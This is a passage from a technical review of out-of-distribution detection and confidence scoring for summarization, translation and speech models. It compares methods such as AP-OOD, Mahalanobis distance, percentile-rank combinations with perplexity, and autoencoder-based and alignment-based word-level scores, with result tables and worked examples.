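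With β = 0, all tokens get the same weight. If there are also as many heads as dimensions and the training texts all have the same length, the formula for d² reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. But the learned queries may not reproduce the inverse covariance matrix, because the loss doesn't force them to point in different directions. At β = 0, the loss for each query is lowest in the direction with the least variance, so all of them could converge to that direction. A larger β creates several local minima, and heads with different random starting points can converge to different ones.

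The full method also allows T queries per head, with one softmax over all token-query pairs. Hofmann and colleagues generally chose M and T so that AP-OOD had as many parameters as the covariance matrix. They trained it on 100,000 texts for 1,000 steps and left the summarization or translation model unchanged.

### Adding examples of unfamiliar text

If examples of unfamiliar text are available, AP-OOD treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is in-domain and trains the queries as a classifier. With N′ unfamiliar texts, the loss is

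$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \frac{1}{N+N'}\left[\sum_{\text{in-domain}} d^2(Z_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unfamiliar}} \log\big(1 - e^{-d^2(Z_i)}\big)\right]$$

where λ sets the influence of the unfamiliar texts. With λ = 1, an unfamiliar text adds 2.35 to the sum if its squared distance is 0.1, but only 0.05 if it is 3. Training therefore concentrates on unfamiliar texts that still look familiar. The logarithm of the query lengths is no longer necessary, because queries of zero would make the loss for unfamiliar texts infinite.

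This approach comes from Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018). Deep SVDD trains a network φ to map ordinary examples close to a fixed centre c, and uses the distance ‖φ(x) − c‖ as the anomaly score. Deep SAD, introduced in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), extends the method to known anomalies by penalizing the inverse of their squared distance from c. Rewarding a large squared distance directly made training diverge, because that loss has no lower bound. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) replaced the inverse with a classification loss like the one above.

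### Results on summarization

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on the BBC summarizer. The table gives the input FPR95, which is the share of out-of-distribution texts a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-domain texts. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

| Score on encoder states | CNN and Daily Mail (%) | Newsroom (%) | Reddit stories (%) | Chat dialogues (%) | Mean (%) |
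|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 99.39 | 88.49 | 51.26 | 3.09 | 60.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.16 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 39.69 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.20 | 36.05 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 27.84 |
| AP-OOD | 12.88 | 5.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the two news collections, because the older methods, except nearest-neighbour search, already detect the Reddit stories and dialogues. The conference abstract gives slightly different averages, 27.77% for the best earlier method and 5.91% for AP-OOD. The gap is smaller on decoder states, with 32.33% for Deep SVDD and 16.26% for AP-OOD.

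The nearest-neighbour method's AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail inputs is 0.543 here, but Ren and colleagues reported 0.887, so the search settings may matter a great deal. All three older methods in the table average the tokens first. The comparison therefore shows that AP-OOD beats averaging, but not whether learned queries are better than scoring each token and taking the minimum or mean. Hofmann and colleagues measured only how well the scores separate sources, so it is also unknown whether AP-OOD predicts bad summaries any better.

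Training with 10,000 web pages as unfamiliar examples lowered AP-OOD's mean FPR95 on inputs to 0.11%, compared with 0.67% for Deep SAD, 0.97% for logistic regression and 22.75% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. For easy cases such as the Reddit stories and dialogues, eight web pages were enough for almost perfect detection by every method tested at that size. The relative Mahalanobis distance needs at least 1,024 examples here to estimate the background covariance.

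### Settings and cost

The choice of β affects the result considerably. On the summarization inputs, the mean FPR95 was 58.64% with β = 0, 3.96% with β = 0.25 and 18.16% with β = 2. Between 0.25 and 2, the FPR95 for CNN and Daily Mail articles rises from 11% to 63%, although Hofmann and colleagues consider the method relatively insensitive to β in that range. With β = 0, the method also does worse than the fitted Mahalanobis distance, which scored 39.69%. This test used 256 heads for 1,024 dimensions, and the heads may have learned similar directions, which the loss permits.

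The version described as unsupervised still needs some unfamiliar text, because Hofmann and colleagues chose β and the number of queries by testing on a held-out part of the web pages. Someone without such text has no comparable way to choose these settings.

Many heads with few queries worked best. With the total number of queries fixed at 1,024, the mean FPR95 was 3.61% for 512 heads of two queries each and 30.39% for a single head. Few heads with many queries also overfitted with only 10,000 training texts. One can check for overfitting by comparing the distances of training texts with those of held-out texts from the same source.

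On this task, summing over the heads worked better than using only the head with the most extreme score, with a mean FPR95 of 5.91% compared with 10.50%. Hofmann and colleagues also examined which output tokens received the most weight, and found it hard to trace a summary's unfamiliarity to one or a few tokens. Although AP-OOD uses information from individual tokens, it doesn't reliably identify the unfamiliar words.

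For a batch of 32 articles of 512 tokens, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance and 28.4 for the encoder. Generating the summaries took about 35 seconds, so the extra time is negligible if the system rejects even a few inputs before generation.

### Why translation remains difficult

On English–French translation, AP-OOD lowered the mean FPR95 to 70.37%, from 77.08% for the best earlier method, perplexity, which is not a similarity score. The table also includes three other scores for the outputs, one of which is the entropy of the model's output probabilities.

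| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity (%) | Entropy (%) | Mahalanobis, decoder (%) | AP-OOD, decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 44.9 | 68.7 | 54.5 | 26.4 |
| Subtitles | 51.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 49.4 |
| Medical | 70.5 | 90.2 | 73.0 | 62.3 |
| Koran | 91.7 | 55.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| News discussions, development set | 85.1 | 76.6 | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| News discussions, test set | 85.7 | 77.6 | 94.0 | 81.6 |
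| Legal | 90.8 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 88.2 |
| News from 2014 | 96.7 | 85.4 | 98.8 | 94.2 |
| Mean | 77.1 | 77.9 | 84.3 | 70.4 |

AP-OOD has the best average, but entropy does better on four of the eight kinds of text. AP-OOD is close to random guessing on legal texts and the 2014 news. On encoder states, it averages 75.25%, compared with 80.27% for nearest-neighbour search.

Perplexity's AUROC for IT texts was 0.913 here, compared with 0.343 in Ren and colleagues' experiment. Both groups trained a standard Transformer on the same benchmark, but Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. It is unclear whether the length of training caused the difference in AUROC.

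Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity is competitive with the other methods in translation because the source sentence leaves few acceptable outputs. When a model spreads its probability over many outputs, the reason is then more likely to be that it lacks knowledge than that several translations are good. This does not explain why all the methods perform poorly.

Ren and colleagues offer two possible reasons: single sentences vary less between sources than whole articles do, and the legal texts share 48.8% of their individual words with the training data, more than any other test set. Length may also matter, because averaging over more tokens makes a small shift easier to detect. If every token state shifts by 0.2 standard deviations and the tokens are independent, the average for a 500-token article moves by 4.5 of its own standard deviations, compared with 0.9 for a 20-token sentence.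 The translation and summarization models also differ in size and training, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of length.

Adding 100,000 sentence pairs from the web as unfamiliar examples lowered AP-OOD's mean FPR95 on encoder states from 75.25% to 49.40%. FPR95 fell from 91.07% to 11.63% for the Koran but rose from 61.55% to 79.79% for medical texts and from 89.19% to 95.91% for legal texts. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the unfamiliar examples determine where the boundary lies, so a developer who expects medical or legal texts should test on those before adding general web text to the training data.

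## Combining similarity with the model's output probability

Similarity scores and output probabilities tend to fail on different texts, so combining them can work better than using either alone. The evidence comes from 400 summaries that people rated for Ren and colleagues. The table gives Kendall's tau between three scores and these ratings, where a positive value means the score works as intended. The two similarity scores use the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to general web text.

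| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Similarity, encoder states | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Similarity, decoder states | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |

Perplexity predicts quality best on the BBC articles, which resemble the model's training data, and worst on the chat dialogues. Decoder similarity shows the opposite pattern. Training adjusts the output probabilities only on training inputs, so they may not be meaningful on very different ones. Similarity does little to distinguish BBC articles from one another, because they all resemble the training data.

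With 100 summaries per source, each tau has a standard error of about 0.07. The value of 0.068 on dialogues is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the drop from 0.256 is about two standard errors of the difference. When Ren and colleagues grouped the outputs by distance instead of by source, perplexity's correlation with quality again fell as distance grew, for both summaries and translations.

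Even on familiar text, a model's output probability is an imperfect guide to quality. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) chose among a translation system's candidates by estimated quality instead of probability. Human evaluators rated the chosen translations significantly higher than the system's usual ones, although the model assigned them much lower probability. However, the experiment compared translations of the same sentence, while a confidence score has to compare outputs for different sentences.

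### Why pooling raises the correlation

Encoder similarity has a tau near zero on three of the four sources, but 0.336 on all four together. An invented example shows how this can happen. Four BBC articles have distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the training data, and their summaries have quality scores of 70, 90, 60 and 80. The nearer article has the better summary in three of the six pairs, so tau is 0. Four dialogues have distances of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and their summaries have quality scores of 30, 50, 20 and 40, so tau is also 0.

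Every BBC article is nearer than every dialogue and has a better summary, so all 16 pairs that mix the two sources are in the right order. Across all eight texts, 22 pairs are right and 6 are wrong:

$$\tau = \frac{22 - 6}{28} = 0.57$$

The distance only reveals which source a text comes from, but the sources differ in quality, so this is enough for a high correlation.

The real data behave similarly. The 400 summaries form 79,800 pairs, 60,000 of which are from different sources. Ignoring ties, pairs from the same source contribute only about 0.01 to encoder similarity's pooled tau of 0.336 and about 0.05 to decoder similarity's 0.385.

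A pooled correlation therefore depends on the mix of texts. If 95% of a system's inputs were BBC articles and 5% were dialogues, fewer than 10% of input pairs would contain one of each. A score that ordered all of those pairs correctly but was useless within each source would have a tau of about 0.1. Developers should measure the correlation on the mix they expect in use.

### Adding percentile ranks

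Perplexity and distance have different scales, so adding the raw numbers would let the larger one dominate. Ren and colleagues add their percentile ranks instead:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \frac{R(x)}{N} \times 100, \qquad \mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}} = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}} + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{distance}}$$

R(x) is the position of a score in a list of N scores, sorted from lowest to highest. A high sum predicts a bad output. Here is the calculation for five invented summaries:

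| Summary | Perplexity | Distance | Perplexity percentile | Distance percentile | Sum | Quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, BBC article | 1.2 | −120 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 85 |
| B, CNN article | 1.3 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| C, difficult BBC article | 2.1 | −80 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 50 |
| D, chat dialogue | 1.6 | 400 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 25 |
| E, Reddit story | 2.9 | 250 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 10 |

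Perplexity alone ranks the dialogue summary D above C, because the model generated D with some confidence. Distance alone ranks C above B and E above D. Adding perplexity and distance puts all five in the right order.

On the real data, the sum of perplexity and decoder similarity placed an "All images are copyrighted" summary among the three worst CNN and Daily Mail outputs.

Adding the two percentile ranks lets a very good rank on one measure cancel a very bad rank on the other. For example, an output at the 1st percentile for perplexity and the 100th for distance has a sum of 101, which is about average. SAGE's geometric mean avoids this problem.

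A deployed system scores one output at a time, so it must rank each score against a stored list of earlier scores, and the rank also depends on what that list contains. If the stored scores all come from BBC articles, a CNN article and a chat dialogue may both rank near the 100th percentile for distance, which hides the difference between them. The list should include scores from the kinds of text that the system will receive.

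### Fitting a linear regression

A regression can learn how much weight each score deserves:

$$\hat q = a + b_1\,\text{perplexity} + b_2\,\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{encoder}} + b_3\,\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{decoder}}$$

Here q̂ is the predicted quality, and RMD is the relative Mahalanobis distance. Ren and colleagues fitted the four coefficients on a random 10% of their data to predict ROUGE-1 for summaries and BLEURT for translations. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with a human-written one. Fitting the coefficients requires reference outputs but no human ratings.

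The random 10% came from the same sources as the test data, so the regression was fitted on examples from every source. Its coefficients may not suit a source that appears only after deployment. The percentile sum has no coefficients to fit, but it always gives both scores equal weight.

### Results on summaries

The table compares the combinations with an external baseline, a natural language inference (NLI) model that checks whether the article supports the summary.

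| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile sum, encoder similarity | 0.186 | 0.134 | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.358 |
| Percentile sum, decoder similarity | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |
| NLI model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

The regression raises the pooled tau to 0.422, from 0.300 for perplexity alone, and the percentile sum does almost as well. The clearest gain within one source is on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where perplexity and decoder similarity have taus of 0.186 and 0.177 separately but 0.350 together. This gain can't come from recognizing the source, because these articles all have the same one.

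The combination does no better than perplexity on BBC articles and worse than decoder similarity alone on dialogues. The NLI model beats both combinations on BBC articles and Reddit stories, but it requires running a separate model on every output.

A score that detects unfamiliar text well may not be useful in combination with perplexity. The logistic regression that separated BBC articles from other sources almost perfectly has a pooled tau of only 0.213 with summary quality when it uses decoder states. Adding its percentile rank to that of perplexity raises tau to 0.330, well below the 0.415 for the relative distance. The classifier gives news articles and dialogues similar scores, although the model summarizes the news articles much better.

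### Results on translations

For English–French translation, Ren and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT. Their two baselines, COMET and Prism, don't need a reference translation. COMET is a large language model fine-tuned on human ratings of translations, and Prism uses the perplexity of a separate translation model trained on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. The combined score in the table is the percentile sum of perplexity and encoder similarity.

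| Text | Perplexity | Similarity | Combined | COMET | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sentences | 0.309 | 0.147 | 0.321 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| News from 2014 | 0.337 | 0.091 | 0.361 | 0.397 | 0.329 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.352 | 0.049 | 0.351 | 0.402 | 0.337 |
| News discussions, test set | 0.375 | 0.115 | 0.410 | 0.443 | 0.342 |
| Legal | 0.389 | 0.197 | 0.382 | 0.324 | 0.179 |
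| Medical | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.230 | 0.253 | 0.188 |
| Koran | 0.222 | −0.071 | 0.161 | 0.359 | 0.192 |
| IT | 0.225 | −0.060 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.151 |
| Subtitles | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.261 | 0.297 | 0.286 |
| Reddit comments | 0.341 | 0.083 | 0.354 | 0.414 | 0.370 |
| All | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.301 |

The combination has the highest correlation across all the texts, at 0.361, but COMET has a higher correlation on eight of the ten sources. If each source contributes equally, nine in ten pairs of texts come from different sources, so the combination's overall lead comes from ordering the sources better. COMET's advantage within sources may be somewhat inflated, because BLEURT, like COMET, was trained on human ratings.

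The combination does better than perplexity alone on six sources and worse on four. The losses are largest on the Koran and IT texts, where similarity has a slight tendency to rank worse translations above better ones.

The legal texts show how a detection failure can help predict quality. They are more familiar than the held-out sentences as measured by relative distance, and they get the best translations of all ten sources.

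Giving similarity more weight does not help here. When Ren and colleagues summed the percentile ranks of perplexity, encoder similarity and decoder similarity, so that similarity made up two thirds of the score, the overall tau for translation fell from 0.361 to 0.311.

### When similarity makes the score worse

A larger test shows what happens when the similarity score is uninformative. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) tests HUQ-MD, which combines a ranking by output probability with one by Mahalanobis distance. The test uses two general-purpose language models on question answering, translation and summarization. It measures how much discarding the least confident outputs improves the average quality of the rest, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than discarding at random.

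| Output length in characters | Output probability | Mahalanobis distance | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 0.40 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.10 |

The combination does worse than probability alone at every length, and it is nearly useless for outputs of 25 to 210 characters. The distance is worse than random in all but the shortest group, so adding it weakens the probability score. These values pool several tasks. On question answering alone, Vashurin and colleagues found that HUQ-MD performed strongly and gave one model's best result on school mathematics problems.

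Unlike in the BBC summarizer's set-up, Vashurin and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on these tasks, so the distance measures similarity to a chosen reference set, not to the models' training data. They also reserved only 1,000 examples per dataset for fitting, which is few for estimating a covariance matrix when the models' vectors have thousands of components.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) offer another possible reason in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* A false answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so its hidden states need not look unusual. They also warn that a low correlation between two scores does not prove that combining them will help, because the second score may simply be noise. Developers should therefore check that each score predicts quality on their own task before combining them.

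### Computing probabilities from reconstructed states

Niehues and Pham combine the signals inside the model. They replace each decoder state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and compute the output probability from that:

$$p_i^{s} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{Auto}(d_i))\big)[y_i]$$

As before, d<sub>i</sub> is the decoder state, FF is the last layer's linear map, and y<sub>i</sub> is the token the model generated. The sentence's score is again its lowest token confidence.

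Unlike the plain reconstruction error, this formula counts an error only if it changes the prediction. Suppose a state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, "small" and "tall". The last layer uses the first number as the raw score for "small" and always gives "tall" a score of 0. The model computes the state (2, 1) and writes "small". The table shows three possible reconstructions.

| State given to the last layer | Reconstruction error | Probability of "small" |
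|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the original | 0 | 0.88 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.50 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | 0.98 |

All three reconstructions have the same error. The first leaves the probability unchanged, because the last layer doesn't use the second number. The second loses the information that favoured "small", so confidence drops. But the third raises confidence, which shows that the formula doesn't penalize every poor reconstruction. If the autoencoder moves an unfamiliar state towards a familiar one in which the same word is very likely, the error doesn't lower the confidence.

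The encoder version reconstructs the encoder states and runs the decoder on them again, with the output tokens fixed:

$$D' = \mathrm{DEC}(\mathrm{Auto}(E), Y)$$

It then computes the probabilities from D′. Neither version needs quality scores, a list of earlier outputs or any parameters beyond the autoencoder's. The decoder version also requires less computation, because it repeats only the last layer.

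### Results on German–English translation

Niehues and Pham tested the combination on the same TED sentences they used for the plain autoencoder. The table again gives the number of faulty sentences found, out of 470.

| Score | Found at 10% review | Found at 20% review |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 83 | 156 |
| Decoder autoencoder alone | 76 | 150 |
| Encoder autoencoder with probability | 77 | 160 |
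| Decoder autoencoder with probability | 80 | 160 |

When 10% of sentences are reviewed, the decoder combination finds three fewer faulty sentences than probability alone. When 20% are reviewed, it finds four more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The combination's best possible F-score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, is 65.9 compared with 64.7 for probability, but this uses a threshold chosen on the test sentences.

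Given the results on the BBC summaries, one would expect a small effect, because the test sentences resemble the training data, and similarity also added nothing to perplexity among the BBC articles.

### Results on speech recognition

The same method helped more in speech recognition. Niehues and Pham trained four models on Switchboard, a collection of over 300 hours of telephone conversations. The models differed only in their number of layers. They tested the models on recordings from both Switchboard and Callhome, another collection of telephone speech.

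They marked each word in a transcript as right or wrong. When a model left out a word, they counted the words on either side as wrong. The table shows the percentage of errors found among the 10% and 20% of words with the lowest confidence. Each model scored confidence on its own transcripts.

| Layers | Probability, 10% review | Combined, 10% review | Probability, 20% review | Combined, 20% review |
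|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.29 | 23.50 | 43.63 | 43.87 |
| 8 | 29.37 | 29.67 | 51.83 | 53.80 |
| 12 | 31.13 | 31.37 | 54.71 | 57.09 |
| 24 | 31.95 | 37.42 | 55.30 | 60.77 |

At 20% review, the gain rises from 0.24 percentage points with 4 layers to 5.47 with 24. At 10%, only the largest model gains noticeably. Niehues and Pham don't report speech results for the autoencoder without probability, so it is unclear how well similarity alone works for speech.

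They also used each model to score the other models' transcripts. Probability was especially poor at finding a model's own errors, presumably because the model had chosen those words for their high probability. Using probability at 20% review, the 24-layer model found 57.54% of the errors in the 12-layer model's transcripts but only 55.30% of its own. With the combined score, the figures were 60.97% and 60.77%.

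Niehues and Pham conclude that the combination removes this disadvantage, but their results support that conclusion only for the largest model. With the combined score, the 12-layer model still found 59.31% of the errors in the 24-layer model's transcripts and 57.09% of those in its own.

### Why stronger models gain more

Niehues and Pham observe that the combination mainly helps stronger models, but they don't test why. The results for models judging each other provide some evidence about the reason. The table shows how many percentage points the combination adds at 20% review.

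| Judging model | 4-layer transcripts | 8-layer transcripts | 12-layer transcripts | 24-layer transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 8 layers | 0.12 | 1.97 | 2.34 | 2.85 |
| 12 layers | 0.07 | 2.17 | 2.38 | 2.70 |
| 24 layers | 1.86 | 3.86 | 3.43 | 5.47 |

One possible explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on familiar speech, which similarity can't detect, so unfamiliar speech may account for more of its remaining errors. The word error rates fit this explanation. From 4 to 24 layers, the rate fell by 42% on the Switchboard recordings (from 20.8% to 12.1%), but by only 31% on Callhome (from 33.2% to 23.0%), which the models had not trained on.

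The judging model matters too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The 4-layer model gains almost nothing even when judging the 24-layer model's transcripts, while the 24-layer model gains 1.86 points when judging the 4-layer model's transcripts. Between 12 and 24 layers, the error rate on Switchboard falls only from 13.0% to 12.1%, but the gain on a model's own transcripts more than doubles.

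The deeper models' hidden states may separate familiar from unfamiliar speech more clearly. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have reproduced the 4-layer model's states so closely that the probabilities hardly changed, which would explain why that model's results are nearly identical with and without the autoencoder. Comparing the four models' reconstruction errors on both Switchboard and Callhome recordings would help decide between these explanations.

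## Finding the source words a model handles badly

Users who can't read a translation can still rephrase their own text if the system marks the words it handles badly. Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, give the example of a tourist asking whether a dish contains an allergen. Translating the question back into the tourist's language may reveal a mistake, but it doesn't give the tourist a straightforward way to fix it.

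Marking words in the translation is less useful to someone who knows little of the target language. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidelines were safe to pass on. Error marks in the Spanish text did not significantly improve their decisions, but a translation back into English did. Two participants found the marks largely unhelpful because they appeared only on the Spanish. The study did not test marks on the English source words.

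### Carrying a score back to the source

Output probabilities and decoder distances belong to target words, unlike encoder distances, so the system needs a word alignment (a list of which target word corresponds to which source word) to assign them to source words. Suppose the model translates "Das Haus ist klein." as "The house is tall." and gives "tall" a probability of 0.1. If the alignment links "tall" to "klein", then "klein" also gets 0.1. When several target words link to the same source word, Niehues and Pham keep the lowest confidence.

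The baseline alignment comes from GIZA, a program that learns from translated sentences which words tend to translate each other. GIZA doesn't use the translation model, so it may fail to align the mistranslated words, which matter most here. A pair like "klein" and "tall" is rare in the correct translations GIZA learns from.

Omitted words are also hard to score, because they have no target word from which to take a score. *OpenKiwi* (2019), a software framework for quality estimation, counts a source word as bad if the translation renders it wrongly or leaves it out. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark for detecting invented and omitted content, scores omitted words by swapping the source and the translation and computing the probability of each source word given the translation. An encoder distance also gives omitted words a score, but it doesn't show whether the model omitted them.

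### Learning the alignment from hidden states

Niehues and Pham replace GIZA with an alignment based on the translation model's own states. If a source word corresponds to a target word, they reason, a network should be able to predict the target word's decoder state mainly from the source word's encoder state. The network has one hidden layer, like their autoencoder. Once trained, it aligns a sentence as follows:

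1. Predict a decoder state from the encoder state of each source word.
2. Compare this prediction with every decoder state in the translation by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Link the source word to the target word with the highest similarity.

In symbols, source word i links to the target word

$$a(i) = \arg\max_j \cos\big(\mathrm{NN}(e_i),\, d_j\big)$$

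where NN is the network, e<sub>i</sub> the encoder state and d<sub>j</sub> the decoder state of target word j. Suppose the network predicts (1, 2) for "klein", and the decoder states are (2, 0) for "house" and (1, 3) for "small". The similarities are 0.45 and 0.99, so "klein" links to "small". Niehues and Pham print a minimum in this formula, which would pick "house", but they describe choosing the strongest link, so the maximum must be what they meant.

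Training the network requires knowing which words correspond, and nobody has labelled them. Niehues and Pham therefore use expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the alignment with the current network and training the network on that alignment. Each estimate is a set of weights rather than a single link per word. The network then learns to minimize the squared error between its prediction and the weighted sum of the decoder states:

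$$\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\mathrm{NN}(e_i),\; \sum_j a_{ij}\, d_j\Big)$$

Without a further constraint, training could link every source word to an easy target such as the full stop. To prevent this, Niehues and Pham divide each similarity by the total for its target word. The table shows invented similarities for an early stage of training, with the resulting weights in brackets.

| Source word | "house" | "small" | Full stop |
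|---|---|---|---|
| "Haus" | 0.5 (0.625) | 0.2 (0.25) | 0.8 (0.32) |
| "klein" | 0.2 (0.25) | 0.5 (0.625) | 0.8 (0.32) |
| Full stop | 0.1 (0.125) | 0.1 (0.125) | 0.9 (0.36) |

Before the division, all three source words match the target full stop best. Afterwards, "Haus" has its largest weight on "house" and "klein" on "small", because the full stop's weight is split among the source words. The weights for one source word needn't add up to 1, but this mainly affects the length of the predicted vector, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

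Sible and Chiang report that they were unable to reimplement this alignment model, so its results still need independent confirmation.

### Results for source words

Niehues and Pham tested the scores on their annotated TED sentences. The table gives the percentage of mistranslated words among the 10% and 20% of source words with the lowest confidence. The scores labeled "with probability" use output probabilities computed from the autoencoder's reconstructed states.

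| Score | Alignment | 10% review | 20% review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | GIZA | 28.90 | 39.86 |
| Encoder autoencoder | None needed | 28.78 | 49.58 |
| Decoder autoencoder | GIZA | 32.21 | 49.51 |
| Encoder autoencoder with probability | GIZA | 29.75 | 40.44 |
| Decoder autoencoder with probability | GIZA | 32.21 | 47.38 |
| Output probability | Learned | 33.38 | 46.34 |
| Decoder autoencoder | Learned | 33.89 | 53.27 |
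| Decoder autoencoder with probability | Learned | 35.58 | 52.62 |

Both the similarity score and the learned alignment help. With GIZA alignment, replacing output probability with the decoder autoencoder adds 9.65 percentage points at 20% review. Replacing GIZA with the learned alignment while keeping output probability adds 6.48 points. Making both changes adds 13.41 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two changes partly find the same errors.

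When 10% of words are reviewed, the learned alignment matters more than the decoder autoencoder. Combined with output probability, the alignment adds 4.48 points, while the autoencoder adds 3.31 with GIZA and only 0.51 with the learned alignment. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 1,540 mistranslated words, so 0.51 points is about eight words and could easily be chance. Combining all three parts gives the best result, 35.58%.

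The choice of alignment can matter as much as the choice of score. Running GIZA in the opposite direction lowered the share of errors found using output probability at 20% review from 39.86% to 34.09%. The learned alignment did better than GIZA at every network size tested. The share was 44.59% with 256 hidden units and 46.34% with 8,192, the size in the table. The larger network has about 8.4 million parameters, or 34 MB, which is 32 times the size of the autoencoder.

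The encoder autoencoder is the simplest option because it needs no alignment. At 20% review, it finds one more error than the decoder autoencoder with GIZA. At 10%, it does no better than output probability.

Most of the marked words are still false alarms. The F-score of the three-part combination never exceeds 27.21 at any threshold, including the one that marks 10% of the words. This implies that the model mistranslated at most about 6% of the source words and that at least 78% of the marked words were translated correctly.

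### Why similarity helps more for words than for sentences

Output probability found slightly more faulty translations than any single autoencoder when scoring whole sentences, but both autoencoders clearly outperformed it when reviewers checked 20% of the source words. Alignment errors can't fully explain this reversal, because the decoder autoencoder still led output probability by 6.93 points when both used the learned alignment.

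A more likely reason is that a word-level score has to locate the error, whereas a low probability on any word can flag a faulty sentence, even if the mistake is elsewhere. Suppose the model is translating "klein" and gives "small" a probability of 0.5 and "little" 0.45. "Small" is correct, but its low probability would make a word-level score wrongly mark "klein". The distance to the training data doesn't necessarily rise just because the model has two good options.

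The results for the second tenth of the reviewed words fit this explanation. A random selection would find 10% of the errors there. Output probability finds 10.96% with GIZA, hardly better than chance, and 12.96% with the learned alignment. The decoder autoencoder with GIZA finds 17.30% and the encoder autoencoder 20.80%. Very low probabilities point to errors about as well as large distances do, but moderately low ones may mostly reflect a choice between acceptable words.

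Rare words could also contribute, since they tend to have unusual encoder states and the model was trained on few examples of them. Niehues and Pham did not test either explanation. A simple first test would be to compare word frequencies among the errors that only one score detects.

### Familiar words in the wrong sense

Similarity is less likely to help when the model mistranslates a common word. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I teach my son English with the 'Learning Time with Timmy' series on Youtube," where the Czech translation used the word for an Englishman instead of the language. "English" must be common in any large English training set, and its use here is ordinary, so its encoder state may well lie close to the training data. Changing "English" to "English language" corrected the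 translation.

Sible and Chiang measure instead how sensitive the translation is to each source word. Their score uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output probability changes when the word's input vector changes slightly:

$$U(x_i) = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\partial x_i^k}\right|$$

Here x<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup> is component k of the vector for source word i. A high score means a small change to the word would affect the translation considerably. The score needs no alignment and depends on the whole sentence, so the same word can score low in one context and high in another.

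They tested it on English–German translation, with GPT-4o marking the mistranslated words. The gradient's best F1 score was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for output probabilities mapped to source words with MGIZA and 0.10 for those mapped with the model's attention weights. They did not compare the gradient with encoder distances.

The formula has a weakness if the same threshold is used for all sentences. It uses the translation's probability rather than the logarithm of that probability, so a translation with a probability of 0.4 gets gradients 4,000 times as large as one with a probability of 0.0001, even if changing a word has the same relative effect on both. Translations of long sentences usually have very low probabilities, so the words in those sentences may rarely be marked. The ranking of words by gradient size within a sentence is unaffected.

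*Perturbation-based QE* (2023) works without access to the model's internals. It changes the source words one at a time, translates each version, and observes which output words change. If too many source words influence an output word, the method marks that word as bad, assuming that the model is relying on irrelevant context. It also lists those source words. A 20-word sentence requires at least 20 extra translations.

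### Recent tests of word-level scores

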